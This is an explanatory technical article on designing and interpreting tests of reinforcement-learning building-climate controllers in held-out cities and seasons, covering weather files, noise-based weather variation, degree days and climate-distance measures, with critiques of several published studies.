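# Testing reinforcement learning on climates and seasons held out of training: how to design the test and how it misleads

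## What a test on an unseen climate or season measures

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to control something by trying actions, receiving a number that grades each outcome, and shifting towards the actions that earn better numbers. Researchers often try it on the heating and cooling of simulated buildings. A controller trained this way learns from the weather of one city or one part of the year, and anyone who wants to install it needs to know how it performs in other weather. The usual check is to run it in a held-out climate or season, meaning a place or period whose weather was not used in training or tuning.

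Suppose a learning program, or agent, controls a thermostat. Every five minutes it receives an observation of the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and perhaps the strength of the sun. It then chooses an action, in this case how hard to heat or cool, and receives a reward, a single number that gets worse the further the room has drifted from its target and the more energy the equipment has used. An episode is one simulated stretch of control from reset to end, such as one day, and the return is the sum of the rewards over that episode. Rewards in building control are usually penalties, so returns are negative and closer to zero is better. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and in most current work it is a neural network.

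A training run takes an agent from random starting weights to a finished policy. The random seed sets those weights, the exploratory actions and often the order of the training days, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different policies. The training run is therefore the unit of replication when comparing methods. Testing one policy on fifty days provides a good deal of information about that policy but little about the method that produced it.

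### Why a training score is not enough

For a long time, researchers graded an agent mostly by its return in the environment where it had trained. In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained several standard algorithms on simulated control tasks and then changed the conditions, for instance by adding sensor noise or altering a robot's mass. They found that training return was a poor basis for choosing an algorithm for the changed conditions.

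Suppose one agent controlling a thermostat has learned to cool hard every afternoon, and another has learned to cool in proportion to how far the outdoor temperature is above the target. If both train on similar desert summer days, they may earn nearly the same return, so their training scores might not distinguish them. In a northern winter, though, the first will chill a building that is already cold.

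Zhao and colleagues distinguish two faults that can cause such a drop. An agent may overfit, learning the quirks of its particular training episodes and doing badly even on new episodes of the same kind. Or it may have learned its training conditions well but fail because the test conditions have different statistics. A difference between training and test conditions is called distribution shift.

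The drop in performance can be large in buildings. In *SustainGym*, a 2023 suite of five simulated energy tasks, Yeh, Li and colleagues trained some agents on a building in summer 2004 weather and others in winter 2003 weather, then tested both groups in the winter weather. The winter-trained agents did much better. The same comparison in a data-centre task, where the carbon intensity of the electricity supply shifted, showed essentially no effect. A shift in the data therefore does not guarantee a loss of performance, and its effect has to be tested.

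### Training contexts and test contexts

The standard vocabulary comes from Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a task as a family of environments, each with its own context, which is the group of settings that distinguish it from the others and stay fixed within an episode. For a building, these settings are the city, the weather file, the dates and the building itself. The outdoor temperature changes during the day, but the context determines the series it follows, so choosing Tucson and 3 March sets the whole day's weather.

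The designer of a test picks a set of contexts for training and another for testing. Write J(π, S) for the average return that a policy π can expect over the contexts in a set S. The held-out score is then J(π, test), and the generalisation gap is

gap(π) = J(π, train) − J(π, test).

A large positive gap means that the policy does worse in the test contexts than in the training contexts. A policy that acts at random will often have a gap near zero, because it is about equally bad everywhere. The gap also depends on how difficult the two sets of contexts are. Heating is easier to control in a mild coastal climate, so a mediocre policy trained in a desert can score better on the coast than in the desert and show a negative gap. Kirk and colleagues recommend the test score as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement. A separate quantity, the robustness gain, is the difference in held-out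 score between a method meant to be robust and its ordinary counterpart. Because it compares two methods in the same weather, the difficulty of that weather matters less, though it still has some effect.

There are three ways in which the training and test sets can relate. In terms of a building in Tucson they look like this:

- Same environment. The agent trains on a set of Tucson days and the tester scores it on those same days. The gap is then zero apart from sampling noise, whatever the agent has learned.
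- New contexts from the same distribution. The tester shuffles the Tucson days, trains on most of them and scores the agent on the rest. A drop here points to overfitting.
- New contexts from a different distribution. The agent trains in Tucson and faces New York, or trains in the first half of the year and faces the second.

A test on an unseen climate or season belongs to the last case, where we can assume the least because the two sets are linked only by what the designer believes they have in common. Kirk and colleagues also argue that generalisation in reinforcement learning is a class of problems with no single best measure of progress, and that a method which helps under one kind of variation may hurt under another. We therefore learn little from the statement that a policy generalises unless the result also specifies the shift, including the training and test cities, the months and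 the building.

The vocabulary also applies outside buildings. Kirk and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that can train only in certain cities or in restricted weather and must then drive elsewhere.

### Frozen policies and policies that keep learning

The tests that Kirk and colleagues survey use zero-shot evaluation, in which the agent gets no further training in the test contexts and no data from them in advance. This rules out methods that fine-tune the network on a few weeks of local data. A controller that kept learning in its new city might do much better after a month than on the first day, or might get worse, but a zero-shot score does not measure either change.

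The zero-shot number is still useful. Current agents often need too much experience, and make too many bad decisions, to learn from scratch in an occupied building. Even an agent that will keep learning has to perform tolerably from the first day. Kirk and colleagues add that if verifying a policy is expensive, a single frozen policy is much more practical than one that must be verified again after every update.

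A policy with frozen weights can still have memory. Many policies are recurrent, so the network carries a summary of earlier observations in the episode. Such a policy can respond to an unusually cold morning by behaving differently in the afternoon, without any change to its weights. This counts as zero-shot because the ability to respond came entirely from training.

### What a new city or season changes

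How much does a change of city alter the problem? The simplest model of a heated room has one equation:

C dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + Q

Here T is the indoor temperature and T_out is the outdoor temperature. R is the thermal resistance of the walls and windows, which is high in a well-insulated room. C is the heat capacity, the heat needed to warm the room by one degree. Q is the net heat from the equipment, the sun and the occupants, and it is negative when the equipment removes more heat than the sun and occupants add. The first term on the right is the heat leaking through the walls, which flows inwards when it is hotter outdoors.

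The weather enters through T_out and the sun's share of Q. These inputs are exogenous, meaning that they affect the room but the agent cannot affect them. R and C describe the building, so they should not change when the designer loads another city's weather.

By the formulas and constants in SustainGym's public code, an imaginary room in its small office, 10 metres by 10 by 3, with 30 square metres of outside wall and 6 of window, gains or loses about 31 watts for each degree of difference with the outdoors. Its heat capacity is 367,500 joules per degree. Ignoring the sun, the occupants, the ground and the neighbouring rooms, the equipment must remove about 500 watts to hold the room at 22 °C when it is 38 °C outside. When it is 0 °C outside, the equipment must add about 680 watts, so the correct action changes sign even though the room is the same. With the equipment off, the room would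 warm by 0.4 °C in the first five minutes in the hot weather and cool by about 0.55 °C in the cold.

The full simulator has many zones, which are usually rooms, and one such equation for each:

C_i dT_i/dt = Σ_j (T_j − T_i)/R_ij + Q_i(equipment) + Q_i(sun) + Q_i(people)

The sum runs over everything that zone i touches, including neighbouring zones, the outdoor air and the ground. In the code, the building type determines the insulation values, and each room's heat capacity is calculated from its volume. Changing the city replaces the table of monthly ground temperatures and the weather file, which supplies air temperature and sunshine. (Each weather file describes a synthetic typical year assembled from months of different real years.) A designer who wants New York insulation in the New York test has to supply it; otherwise, the test uses the same building in every city.

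Yeh and colleagues describe the result as a shift in the transition dynamics, the rule by which one state leads to the next, while the possible states, the actions and the reward stay the same. That is correct if the weather counts as part of the rule. But the physics of the building has not changed. Given the same indoor temperatures, outdoor readings and action, the next indoor temperature would be the same in New York as in Tucson. The two cities differ in which outdoor readings occur and in what order.

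Ground temperatures can differ a lot between climates. From January to July, the code's monthly ground temperatures range from 11.9 to 23.3 °C for Tucson and from −0.2 to 14.0 °C for New York. In each of those months except January, the New York figure is below the lowest Tucson one. For most of a New York test, an agent trained on the Tucson months would receive ground temperatures below any it had seen in training. There is no particular reason to expect a neural network to respond sensibly to such readings, even where the right response is to continue a linear trend it has already learned. The test therefore largely measures how well the agent extrapolates to inputs outside its training range.

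A weather shift therefore also differs from the gap between simulation and reality. That gap comes from errors in the model of the building, such as a wrong value for R or a missing heat source, and Yeh and colleagues say explicitly that their shifts are not of this kind. Changing the city leaves the simulator, and any errors in it, unchanged.

### A published design

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) provides a good example of such a test, with public code. The test uses SustainGym's building task with one agent per zone. Each agent observes its own zone's temperature, the outdoor and ground temperatures, the sunshine and the heat given off by occupants, but it does not observe the other zones. Its action is a number from −1 (full cooling) to 1 (full heating), and all the agents share one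 reward. Kirk and colleagues exclude problems with several agents from their survey, but their vocabulary still applies because the agents' separate rules together form one policy with one return.

An episode is one day of 288 five-minute steps. At every step the reward is

r = −(1 − β)‖a‖ − β‖T_target − T‖

where a is the list of actions, T the list of zone temperatures, and the bars stand for the length of a list treated as a vector, the root of the sum of squares. The weight β sets comfort against energy, and Qu and colleagues kept it at its default. In the public code the default is 0.999, with an extra factor of 24 on the energy term. One zone running at full power therefore costs 0.024 per step, and one zone a single degree off target costs 0.999, about forty times as much. The return in this task is very nearly a measure of how well the agents hold the temperature. By default the target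 is 22 °C in every city, and SustainGym's reset routine starts each episode with all zones at the target, so no episode inherits a building that has already overheated.

Qu and colleagues add 9,000 to each return and divide the result by 9,000, so a score of 1 means no penalty. A score of 0 corresponds to an average penalty of about 31 per step, and a difference of 0.01 corresponds to about 0.3 per step. With a single zone, a difference of 0.01 would be about a third of a degree of average error.

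Qu and colleagues train each method in Tucson on days 1 to 200 of the weather file (1 January to 19 July). They train each method five times, with a different random seed each time. Each training run lasts 600 episodes (172,800 steps) drawn from those days, and each test lasts 50 episodes. The networks are recurrent and carry a memory of the day so far. Qu and colleagues number six cities from least to most different from Tucson: Tucson itself, Tampa, Honolulu, El Paso, Seattle and New York. They build three experiments from these cities.

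| Experiment | Training | Test | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | Tucson, days 1–200 | All six cities, days 1–200 | City |
| Season | Tucson, days 1–200 | Tucson, days 400–600 | Dates |
| Climate and season | Tucson, days 1–200 | New York, days 400–600 | City and dates |

The training conditions are the same in every row (except for one method, described below), so the rows differ only in where and when the test happens. The Tucson test in the climate experiment is a same-environment test because it draws on the days used for training, and 600 uniform draws from 200 days would include about 190 of them. Every other test targets a different distribution. No test uses fresh Tucson days from the same part of the year, so if a score falls in another city, the design cannot separate the effect of overfitting to particular Tucson days from the effect of the change of climate.

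Two of the labels may be misleading. A weather file covers 365 days, so the dates behind "days 400 to 600" depend on how the code handles day numbers above 365. Qu and colleagues also list Seattle with the weather type "Cool_Marine". In SustainGym's code, that type loads a file from Port Angeles, a town on the coast northwest of Seattle, and the location name sets only the ground temperature. If Qu and colleagues passed the labels to the code as listed, the Seattle test combines Port Angeles weather with Seattle ground temperatures.

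The methods compared all train a team of agents to act separately toward a shared goal. Each agent learns to estimate the value of its own possible actions, and training ties these estimates to a value for the whole team. Qu and colleagues use three such schemes. VDN adds the agents' values together. QMIX combines them through a network in which a rise in one agent's value can never lower the team's. QTRAN learns a separate estimate for the team and penalises disagreement with the sum of the agents' values. Each scheme appears in an ordinary version, two new robust versions, and a version of GroupDR, an earlier robust method, making twelve methods in all.

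The two new robust versions train the agents as if real conditions could be worse than the simulator's, within a margin the designer sets. This is meant to reduce how much performance the policy loses when real conditions differ from those in training. One version defines the margin by total variation, a distance between probability distributions. The other uses ρ-contamination, which assumes that with a small probability ρ the next state could be anything.

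Qu and colleagues chose that margin by training in Tucson and checking the results in Tampa and Honolulu. Those two cities are therefore validation climates for the robust versions, because their weather helped to pick the margin even though the agents never trained there. El Paso, Seattle and New York remain held out for these versions. GroupDR needs several environments by construction, and it trained on data from the five cities other than New York. New York is thus the only city whose weather no method used for training or for choosing a setting.

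## Choosing the weather data

Qu and colleagues represent each city with one weather file describing a typical year. Such a file can show how a policy trained on Tucson weather handles ordinary New York weather, but not how it would cope with the hottest New York summer in a decade, because the file contains no such summer. The designer therefore has to decide what the test should establish before choosing the weather data.

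| Claim to test | Weather that can support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The policy works in another city's ordinary weather | A typical-year file for that city or, better, several recorded years | A single file shows no variation between years |
| It works in other years in the same city | Several recorded years, none of them used in training | Records have gaps, and suppliers disagree |
| It copes with a heatwave | Recorded years that contain one | Such events are few, so the estimate is rough |
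| It will work in the climate of 2050 | Files from several climate models and emissions scenarios | The result holds only if the scenarios do |

### How a typical year is made

Most weather files that come with building simulators describe typical years. The usual American set is TMY3, the third edition of the "typical meteorological year", which the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory assembled for more than a thousand places from records ending in 2005. Each file combines months from different years, so January might date from 1988 and February from 2003.

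Lyu and Zhou (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Centre-Outward Rankings of Random Objects*, describe how the laboratory chooses each month. Take January. Every January on record gets a score for how far its daily weather departs from that of all the Januaries together:

score(i) = Σ_m w_m × average over x of |F_i,m(x) − F_m(x)|

m stands for one daily measure of temperature, humidity, wind or sunshine, such as the day's maximum temperature. F_i,m(x) is the share of days in January of year i on which that measure was at or below x, F_m(x) is the same share over all the Januaries, and w_m is the measure's weight. The laboratory shortlists the five Januaries with the lowest scores, then picks one whose means and medians are close to the long-term values and which has no unusually long run of extreme days. It does the same for the other eleven months and smooths the joins between months.

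A January with a severe cold spell has too many very cold days, so it tends to score badly. If it reaches the shortlist, the check on long runs can still remove it. The file also loses variation between years, because it holds only one example of each month. Neighbouring months usually come from different years, so a drought that lasted from May to August will not appear as a single event.

The choice of month is also uncertain. Lyu and Zhou took 40 to 50 years of records from 40 US stations and identified, for each station and calendar month, the years that could be the most typical at 95% confidence. Their measure of closeness leaves out sunshine. The median number of candidates was eight. Degree days, a rough measure of the demand for heating or cooling, differed among those candidates by a median of 20% of the monthly mean. At Olympia, Washington, nine Januaries qualified, with 2004 first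 in the TMY3 ranking and 2002 the most typical by Lyu and Zhou's own estimate. They suggest simulating all the candidates and reporting the range.

### How far real years depart from it

A typical year never occurred, so it has no meter readings. Researchers therefore compare typical with actual years by simulating a building under the weather of each. Hong, Chang and Lin (2013) did this in *A Fresh Look at Weather Impact on Peak Electricity Demand* for three sizes of office at two levels of efficiency in 17 climates, using the TMY3 file and each year from 1980 to 2009. Across these cases, the energy for heating, cooling and ventilation in a single year ranged from 18% below the typical-year figure to 37% above it. For a large office in Chicago, the lowest and highest years were 23% to 28% apart, depending on the building's efficiency. Peak electricity demand in the medium-sized office ranged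 from 21% below the typical-year figure to 32% above it.

Other comparisons give smaller numbers. Kneifel and O'Rear (2016), in *An Assessment of Typical Weather Year Data Impacts vs. Multi-year Weather Data*, cite one for offices in four US cities, where annual consumption varied from −4.0% to +6.1%. That figure covers the whole building, including lighting and equipment that the weather hardly affects, and Hong and colleagues' own range for whole buildings is a similar −7.8% to +9.7%. (Kneifel and O'Rear describe Hong and colleagues' results as measured consumption, but they came from simulation.)

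*Bottom-up energy supply optimization of a national building stock* (2020) models the energy demand of German buildings in the weather of each year from 2010 to 2015 and compares the totals with national energy statistics, which provides some check against real consumption. In the cold year of 2010, modelled demand was 17% above average in the north but only 11% above average in the south-west, so how far demand departs from average in a given year depends on the region.

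The typical year can also be wrong on average. Leffel, Wang and Horsey (2026), in *Reliance on typical weather data misrepresents cooling and heating energy use*, simulated homes at more than 500 US urban locations in 23 actual years. Compared with those years, simulations using TMY3 underestimated cooling energy by 11.7% and overestimated heating energy by 13.6%. Both errors are in the direction one would expect if the climate has warmed since the weather in the files was recorded, and if cities are warmer than the airports where most of the stations stand. A test on such a file is therefore probably easier for a cooling policy than actual use would be.

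These errors may not cancel when two policies are compared in the same weather. Hong and colleagues simulated an efficient and a less efficient version of each office in the same weather, and the saving varied from year to year. In San Francisco, Albuquerque, Boise, Vancouver and Helena, the typical year usually put the saving in heating, cooling and ventilation energy at or above the top of the thirty-year range. A robustness gain is also a difference between two simulations in the same weather, so one typical year could misstate it in the same way. However, Hong and colleagues also cite studies of offices in Hong Kong and mainland China which concluded that typical years are good enough for comparing designs.

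### Recorded years, reanalysis and future climates

Recorded years restore the extremes and the real order of events, and they pair each heatwave with the sunshine and humidity that occurred during it. Testing on several recorded years also shows how much a score varies from year to year, which is why some crop trials hold out whole years. Recorded data still contain errors. Hong and colleagues cite a comparison of three data sets for the same place in 2010, in which the choice of data set changed simulated annual energy by up to 7% and monthly loads by up to 40%.

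Where a station's record has gaps, or no station is nearby, the designer can use reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather with a weather model corrected by observations. Reanalysis gives a complete record on a grid, but it tends to blur anything smaller than a grid cell, such as a hot city centre. Hong and colleagues' thirty "actual" years came from a supplier that blends station observations with reanalysis. Those years generally had more sunshine than the TMY3 files, and they give this as the main reason that the typical years came out lower. Part of the difference between typical and actual years may therefore come from the data sources. A test that trains a policy on a TMY3 file and scores it on a reanalysis-based year has the same problem, because it changes the data source as well as the year. The designer can avoid this by taking both sets of weather data from the same source.

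Researchers build weather files for future climates from the output of a global climate model run under an assumed path of emissions. They downscale that output, converting values for large grid cells into weather at one site. One common method shifts and stretches today's typical year to match the projected monthly changes. The result is a typical year for 2050 that, like the original, lacks unusual extremes. Its hot days are hotter, but it contains no new ten-day heatwave. To support a claim about heatwaves in 2050, researchers need projected years that contain them.

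A test needs more than one future weather file, because nobody knows which scenario will hold. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) runs a warmer and a cooler case alongside the reference case in its energy projections. In the warmer case, extra cooling raises the electricity that buildings purchase in 2050 by 4%. A controller test can do the same and report a score for each case.

### Adding noise to one year

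Noise is the cheapest way to get more weather out of a single file. Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues (2024), in *Sinergym*, build it into their software, which connects learning agents to EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. They use an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a constant pull back towards its mean. Jang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control*, write it out for steps of one hour, and for a step of any length Δt it becomes

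x(t + Δt) = x(t) − (Δt/τ)(x(t) − μ) + σ √(2Δt/τ) Z

The simulator adds x(t) to the recorded temperature at time t. Z is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution at every step, and μ is the long-run average of the noise. The time constant τ sets how slowly a departure fades, and σ is very nearly the standard deviation of the noise when τ is much longer than the step. With τ at 24 hours, an excess of 3 °C at noon today shrinks on average to about 1.1 °C by noon tomorrow. (The equation printed in the Sinergym paper does not match this process, so anyone reproducing the noise should work from the code.)

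*Weather sequences for predicting HVAC system behaviour in residential units* (2012) requires any generated weather to preserve each variable's distribution and its autocorrelation, the tendency of one hour to resemble the last. The links between variables matter too, since adding noise to temperature alone can put a hot afternoon under the thick cloud of a cool one. Resampling is an alternative that keeps each hour's temperature, sunshine and humidity together if the designer resamples whole days or weeks. *Resampling Methods that Generate Time Series Data* (2025) argues for resampling because a building that lasts more than 50 years will be exposed to more varied weather than a median year contains.

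### Five noisy copies of New York

Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026), in *One Agent per Zone*, use noise for their main test. They control a simulated three-storey office with 15 heated and cooled zones. Their method, active inference, gives each zone an agent that plans two hours ahead using a probabilistic model of the zone. They compare it with three rule-based controllers and three versions of MADDPG, a reinforcement-learning method for teams of agents. They trained all the learning controllers on a single year, the TMY3 file for New York's Kennedy airport, and switched learning off before testing.

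The main test set is five copies of that same year with noise added to temperature (σ = 1.5 °C) and humidity. The test also uses one typical year from each of two unseen climates, a hot one (Davis-Monthan, an air base in Tucson) and a cool one (Port Angeles, the town whose weather SustainGym loads for its "Cool_Marine" type). Four of the nine controllers show the pattern. The first number in each cell is the year's peak power for heating and cooling, in kilowatts (lower is better). The second is a comfort score, which is 1 if every zone stays within the comfort range during working hours.

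| Controller | Noisy New York (mean of five) | Hot climate | Cool climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 88.3 / 0.912 | 102.0 / 0.798 | 48.5 / 0.928 |
| Reactive rule | 93.8 / 0.916 | 99.9 / 0.840 | 50.5 / 0.921 |
| Proactive rule | 90.9 / 0.946 | 95.2 / 0.884 | 48.5 / 0.947 |
| MADDPG with floor meters | 97.0 / 0.926 | 99.1 / 0.848 | 57.7 / 0.899 |

Active inference's success on the noisy copies did not predict its performance in Arizona. It had the lowest mean peak of any method in the noisy years, but in Arizona's hot climate it had the worst comfort of the eight controllers tested and a higher peak than the other three in the table.

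The noisy copies were still worth running. On the original New York year, one setting of the proactive rule had a peak of only 82.8 kW, lower than active inference's. On the noisy copies, the same setting's peak averaged 92.8 kW. An annual peak is a single 15-minute value, and on the original year the rule had happened to miss the worst day. Kasnesis and colleagues conclude that results from one year can mislead and recommend testing on several noisy years.

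Five noisy copies are nevertheless a long way from five independent years. Every copy has the same cold fronts in the same weeks and the same sunshine hour by hour. Suppose a controller's score in copy k is

S_k = A + b + e_k

where A is its average over all New York years, b is the effect of having picked this particular base year, and e_k is the effect of the noise. If the noise effects are independent, the average of five scores has variance Var(b) + Var(e)/5. More copies shrink the second term and leave the first as it was. The spread between copies, which gives the ± in a results table, reflects only e. It contains no information about b, and for a claim about New York's other years b is probably the larger part.

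Each controller's annual energy use had a standard deviation of 2% to 3% across the copies. Thirty independent draws with a standard deviation of 2.5% would span about 10% from lowest to highest, while annual energy use varied by 23% to 28% across Hong and colleagues' thirty years of Chicago weather. The comparison is only approximate because the city and the building differ.

The formula for the noise supports the same conclusion. Kasnesis and colleagues do not state its time constant, τ. If τ was 24 hours, the annual mean temperature would vary between copies with a standard deviation of about 0.11 °C, and a τ of one week would raise that only to about 0.3 °C. In Fairbanks, Helena and Duluth, the most variable of Hong and colleagues' cities, the annual mean varied by more than 3.7 °C over thirty years. The noise will not produce a heatwave either. With τ at 24 hours, a five-day spell averaging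 5 °C above the base year would be almost six standard deviations from the mean.

The copies do support the narrower claim that a controller has not simply learned the exact sequence of one year and can tolerate small departures from it. They provide little more evidence about other New York years than a single year would.

### Choosing training weather by the agent's uncertainty

Jang and colleagues wanted an agent that does well in ordinary Arizona weather and still copes with extremes. They used the same noise process to vary the training weather, and chose which weather to train in based on the agent's own uncertainty. They could adjust five values of μ, one each for temperature, humidity, wind speed, wind direction and sunshine. These values form a list φ, and φ₀ is the unaltered Arizona year.

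The agent includes a network that predicts its future return. Jang and colleagues switch off random parts of this network, record the prediction, and repeat the process several times. The variance of the predictions is the uncertainty, L(φ). They then adjust φ step by step to increase

L(φ) − γ‖φ − φ₀‖

and train the agent in the weather that results. The second term, with its weight γ, keeps the search from wandering off to weather that could never occur. One version of the method, ActivePLR, also returns to earlier weather on which the network's predictions were poor.

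They trained each method five times in a small five-zone office and tested it in the Arizona year and in five extremes, which they call a hot drought, a wet and windy storm, a humid heatwave, a cold snap and erratic weather. In the plain Arizona year, ActivePLR earned 9% more reward than an ordinary agent trained on that year alone. Its advantage over all six tests was 3%, so it must have averaged less than that in the five extremes, the conditions it was built for.

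Jang and colleagues also trained agents on weather drawn at random from very wide ranges, such as −31 to 61 °C for temperature. In extreme weather, those agents did about as well as a rule-based controller and worse than the ordinary agent trained only on Arizona weather. They suspect that much of the random weather was too unrealistic to teach the agents anything useful, which would mean that variety in training helps only if the weather is plausible.

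Each extreme shifts the averages of the Arizona year for the whole simulation, so the "cold snap" lasts all year. A real cold snap arrives within a day or two in a building that was running normally, and the test leaves out that transition.

Jang and colleagues saw that their handmade extremes might be unrealistic, so they added a second test based on 120 typical-year files from across the United States. A close relative of ActivePLR beat every baseline in all 120 cases, with a median improvement of 5% over the ordinary agent. However, these cases are better described as variations on Arizona than as 120 American climates, because the agents were not run on the files themselves. For each file, Jang and colleagues fitted the noise process to the hourly differences from the Arizona year, then ran the Arizona year with that kind of noise added. A northern city may be 20 °C colder than Arizona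 in January and 10 °C colder in July, but the fitted process has a single mean, so it turns this regular seasonal pattern into slow random drift that could fall in any month.

### Describing the weather

To judge a test, readers need to see how its weather compares with the training weather, and a climate label or an annual mean does not show this. Campoy-Nieves and colleagues' table of weather files lists mean temperatures of 9.9 °C for Chicago and 9.3 °C for Port Angeles, but Chicago has hot summers and cold winters, while the sea keeps Port Angeles mild all year. A location's climate label can also change from year to year. When Hong and colleagues classified each year separately, Helena's thirty years showed the conditions of five different climate zones.

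Degree days separate such places. For a chosen base temperature,

heating degree days = Σ over days of max(0, base − daily mean)

cooling degree days = Σ over days of max(0, daily mean − base)

A day averaging 8 °C adds 10 heating degree days when the base is 18 °C. The base has to appear beside the figure because conventions differ. Hong and colleagues, for example, use 18 °C for heating and 10 °C for cooling.

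Totals don't show the extremes, so a description should also give quantiles of the hourly temperature, such as the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles. The share of test hours outside the range of the training weather is also worth reporting, because the network has to extrapolate in those hours. The same quantities can later measure the distance between two climates.

Neither degree days nor quantiles reflect the order of the days. Five days at 28 °C followed by five at 18 °C give the same figures as ten days that alternate between the two. But a heavy building stores heat and will be much harder to cool by the fifth hot day in a row. The lengths of the longest hot and cold spells reflect these runs of days. A spell needs a stated threshold, such as the 95th percentile of daily mean temperature in the training weather, and the threshold should be the same for the training and test sets.

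All these figures should cover only the dates used in the test. Qu and colleagues' climate experiment uses 1 January to 19 July, so a full-year summary for New York would include August and autumn weather that no episode reaches. If the weather includes noise, the description should also give μ, σ and τ for each variable, the random seeds, and the name of the underlying weather file.

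## Splitting by place

The smallest test split by place uses one training city and one test city. Larger tests add climates to the training set, the test set, or both, and each addition changes what we can conclude from the result.

### One training climate or several

Training in a single city, as in Qu and colleagues' design, suits a test of how a controller developed in one place performs when installed in another. A supplier who wants one policy for many places can train it in several cities instead. Sinergym's documentation page *Weathers* describes an easy way to do this, in which the designer lists several weather files and the simulator draws one for each episode.

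With a fixed training budget, each added climate leaves less training time for the others. Qu and colleagues' 600 one-day episodes, spread over six cities, would give the agent 100 days in each. The methods in a comparison should also train on the same climates. GroupDR was the only method trained on five cities, so its scores reflect the extra weather as well as the method. Training an ordinary agent on the same five cities would separate the two effects.

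If the budget allows only one training city, the choice of city matters. In *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling*, Yu, Schreck and colleagues (2025) trained one agent each in London, New York, Beijing, Hong Kong and Singapore, then tested every agent in all five cities. The agents controlled the heating and cooling thresholds and the ventilation of a simplified building in an urban climate model. Each agent trained on one year of weather and was tested on the previous year's, so even the test in its own city used weather it had not seen.

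In each city, Yu and colleagues gave the best agent five points and the worst agent one, then added up the points. New York's agent came first, followed by those from Beijing, Hong Kong, London and Singapore. Most agents still beat the model's default settings in other cities, but Singapore's did not. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents trained in cities with large temperature swings transfer better, which is plausible because an agent trained in Singapore has no cold days in its training data. But five cities are too few to establish this, and the points don't show whether an agent won by a little or a lot. The totals also include each agent's score in its own city, so they do not measure transfer alone.

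### Measuring the distance between climates

To call a test climate near or far, the designer needs a number. The Wasserstein distance is a good choice because it compares the whole range of temperatures in two cities. Take the same number of readings from each, sort each list from coldest to hottest, pair the lists off in that order and average the gaps:

W(A, B) = (1/n) Σ_k |a_(k) − b_(k)|

Here a_(k) is the k-th coldest reading in city A, b_(k) is the k-th coldest in city B, and n is the number of readings in each list. The result is in degrees Celsius.

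A real calculation should use hourly readings from the dates of the test, but monthly means are enough for an example. SustainGym's code happens to supply them, because its ground temperatures look like monthly mean air temperatures delayed by three months. New York's lowest value falls in May and its highest in October, and the yearly mean of 12.5 °C is close to the 12.6 °C that Sinergym lists as the mean air temperature at the same weather station. Moving the values back three months gives approximate air temperatures for January to July, roughly the dates of Qu and colleagues' climate experiment. Sorted from coldest to hottest, they are:

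| | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson (°C) | 12.7 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 30.4 | 31.2 |
| New York (°C) | −0.2 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.7 | 25.0 |
| Gap | 12.9 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 12.4 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 6.2 |

The seven gaps average 10.5 °C. The next table repeats the calculation for the other test cities and adds heating and cooling degree days for the same months, both with a base of 18 °C. Monthly means average out short hot and cold spells, so hourly data would give somewhat higher degree days.

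| City | Number in Qu and colleagues' list | Distance from Tucson (°C) | Heating degree days | Cooling degree days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | 1 | 0 | 330 | 1,200 |
| Tampa | 2 | 1.7 | 230 | 970 |
| Honolulu | 3 | 5.1 | 0 | 1,350 |
| El Paso | 4 | 3.5 | 690 | 810 |
| Seattle | 5 | 11.2 | 1,510 | 0 |
| New York | 6 | 10.5 | 1,690 | 330 |

Honolulu averages only 2.3 °C warmer than Tucson over these months, but it has neither Tucson's cool winter nor its very hot June, and the Wasserstein distance reflects both differences. Degree days also show how the task changes. Moving from Tucson to New York adds about 1,360 heating degree days and removes about 870 cooling degree days, so heating becomes the main task for an agent that learned mostly to cool.

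Qu and colleagues report that performance falls as their cities become less like Tucson. Their order differs from one based on temperature alone, by which El Paso is closer to Tucson than Honolulu is, and New York is closer than Seattle. It may be reasonable on another measure, since New York has the coldest months of the six cities. Whether scores fall with distance depends on how the designer measures distance, so the designer should choose the measure before anyone sees the scores, and publish it.

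The distance should cover the variables that the simulator uses. SustainGym takes air temperature and sunshine from the weather file and ignores humidity. Tampa is far more humid than Tucson, but the two are close on the variables this simulator uses. Tampa would be a harder test in a real building, where the cooling equipment also has to remove moisture from the air. For a simulator that does model humidity, the designer can calculate a distance for each variable and divide it by that variable's standard deviation in the training climate to put them all on one scale.

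### Interpolation and extrapolation

The Wasserstein distance between two places is the same in both directions, but transfer may be harder in one direction than the other. Tucson and Honolulu, for example, are 5.1 °C apart by this measure. In the monthly figures above, Tucson ranges from 12.7 to 31.2 °C and Honolulu from 22.5 to 26.9 °C. An agent trained in Tucson and tested in Honolulu interpolates, because every Honolulu month lies within the range covered in training, while an agent trained in Honolulu and tested in Tucson has to extrapolate in five of the seven months.

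The share of test hours outside the training range measures this difference. Calculating it requires hourly data, because a Tucson night can be much colder than the monthly mean. It should also account for combinations of variables, since a cold, bright morning may be new to an agent that has trained on cold mornings and bright mornings only separately.

A policy that responds mainly to indoor temperature may still perform well in outdoor conditions absent from its training, because it can use the indoor reading to decide when to heat or cool. Distance and range describe how demanding the test is, but the policy's performance can only be found by running the test.

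### Near or far test climates

Ecologists have long argued about how far test sites should be from training sites. They train models on field plots, for example to predict forest biomass, and use the predictions to fill in a map. To cross-validate a model, they leave out some plots, train on the rest, score its predictions on the plots left out, and repeat with other plots. Neighbouring plots resemble each other, so if ecologists pick the test plots at random, most will have a training plot nearby, and the model can score well by predicting values close to those of the neighbours. Spatial cross-validation avoids this by leaving out whole blocks of territory.

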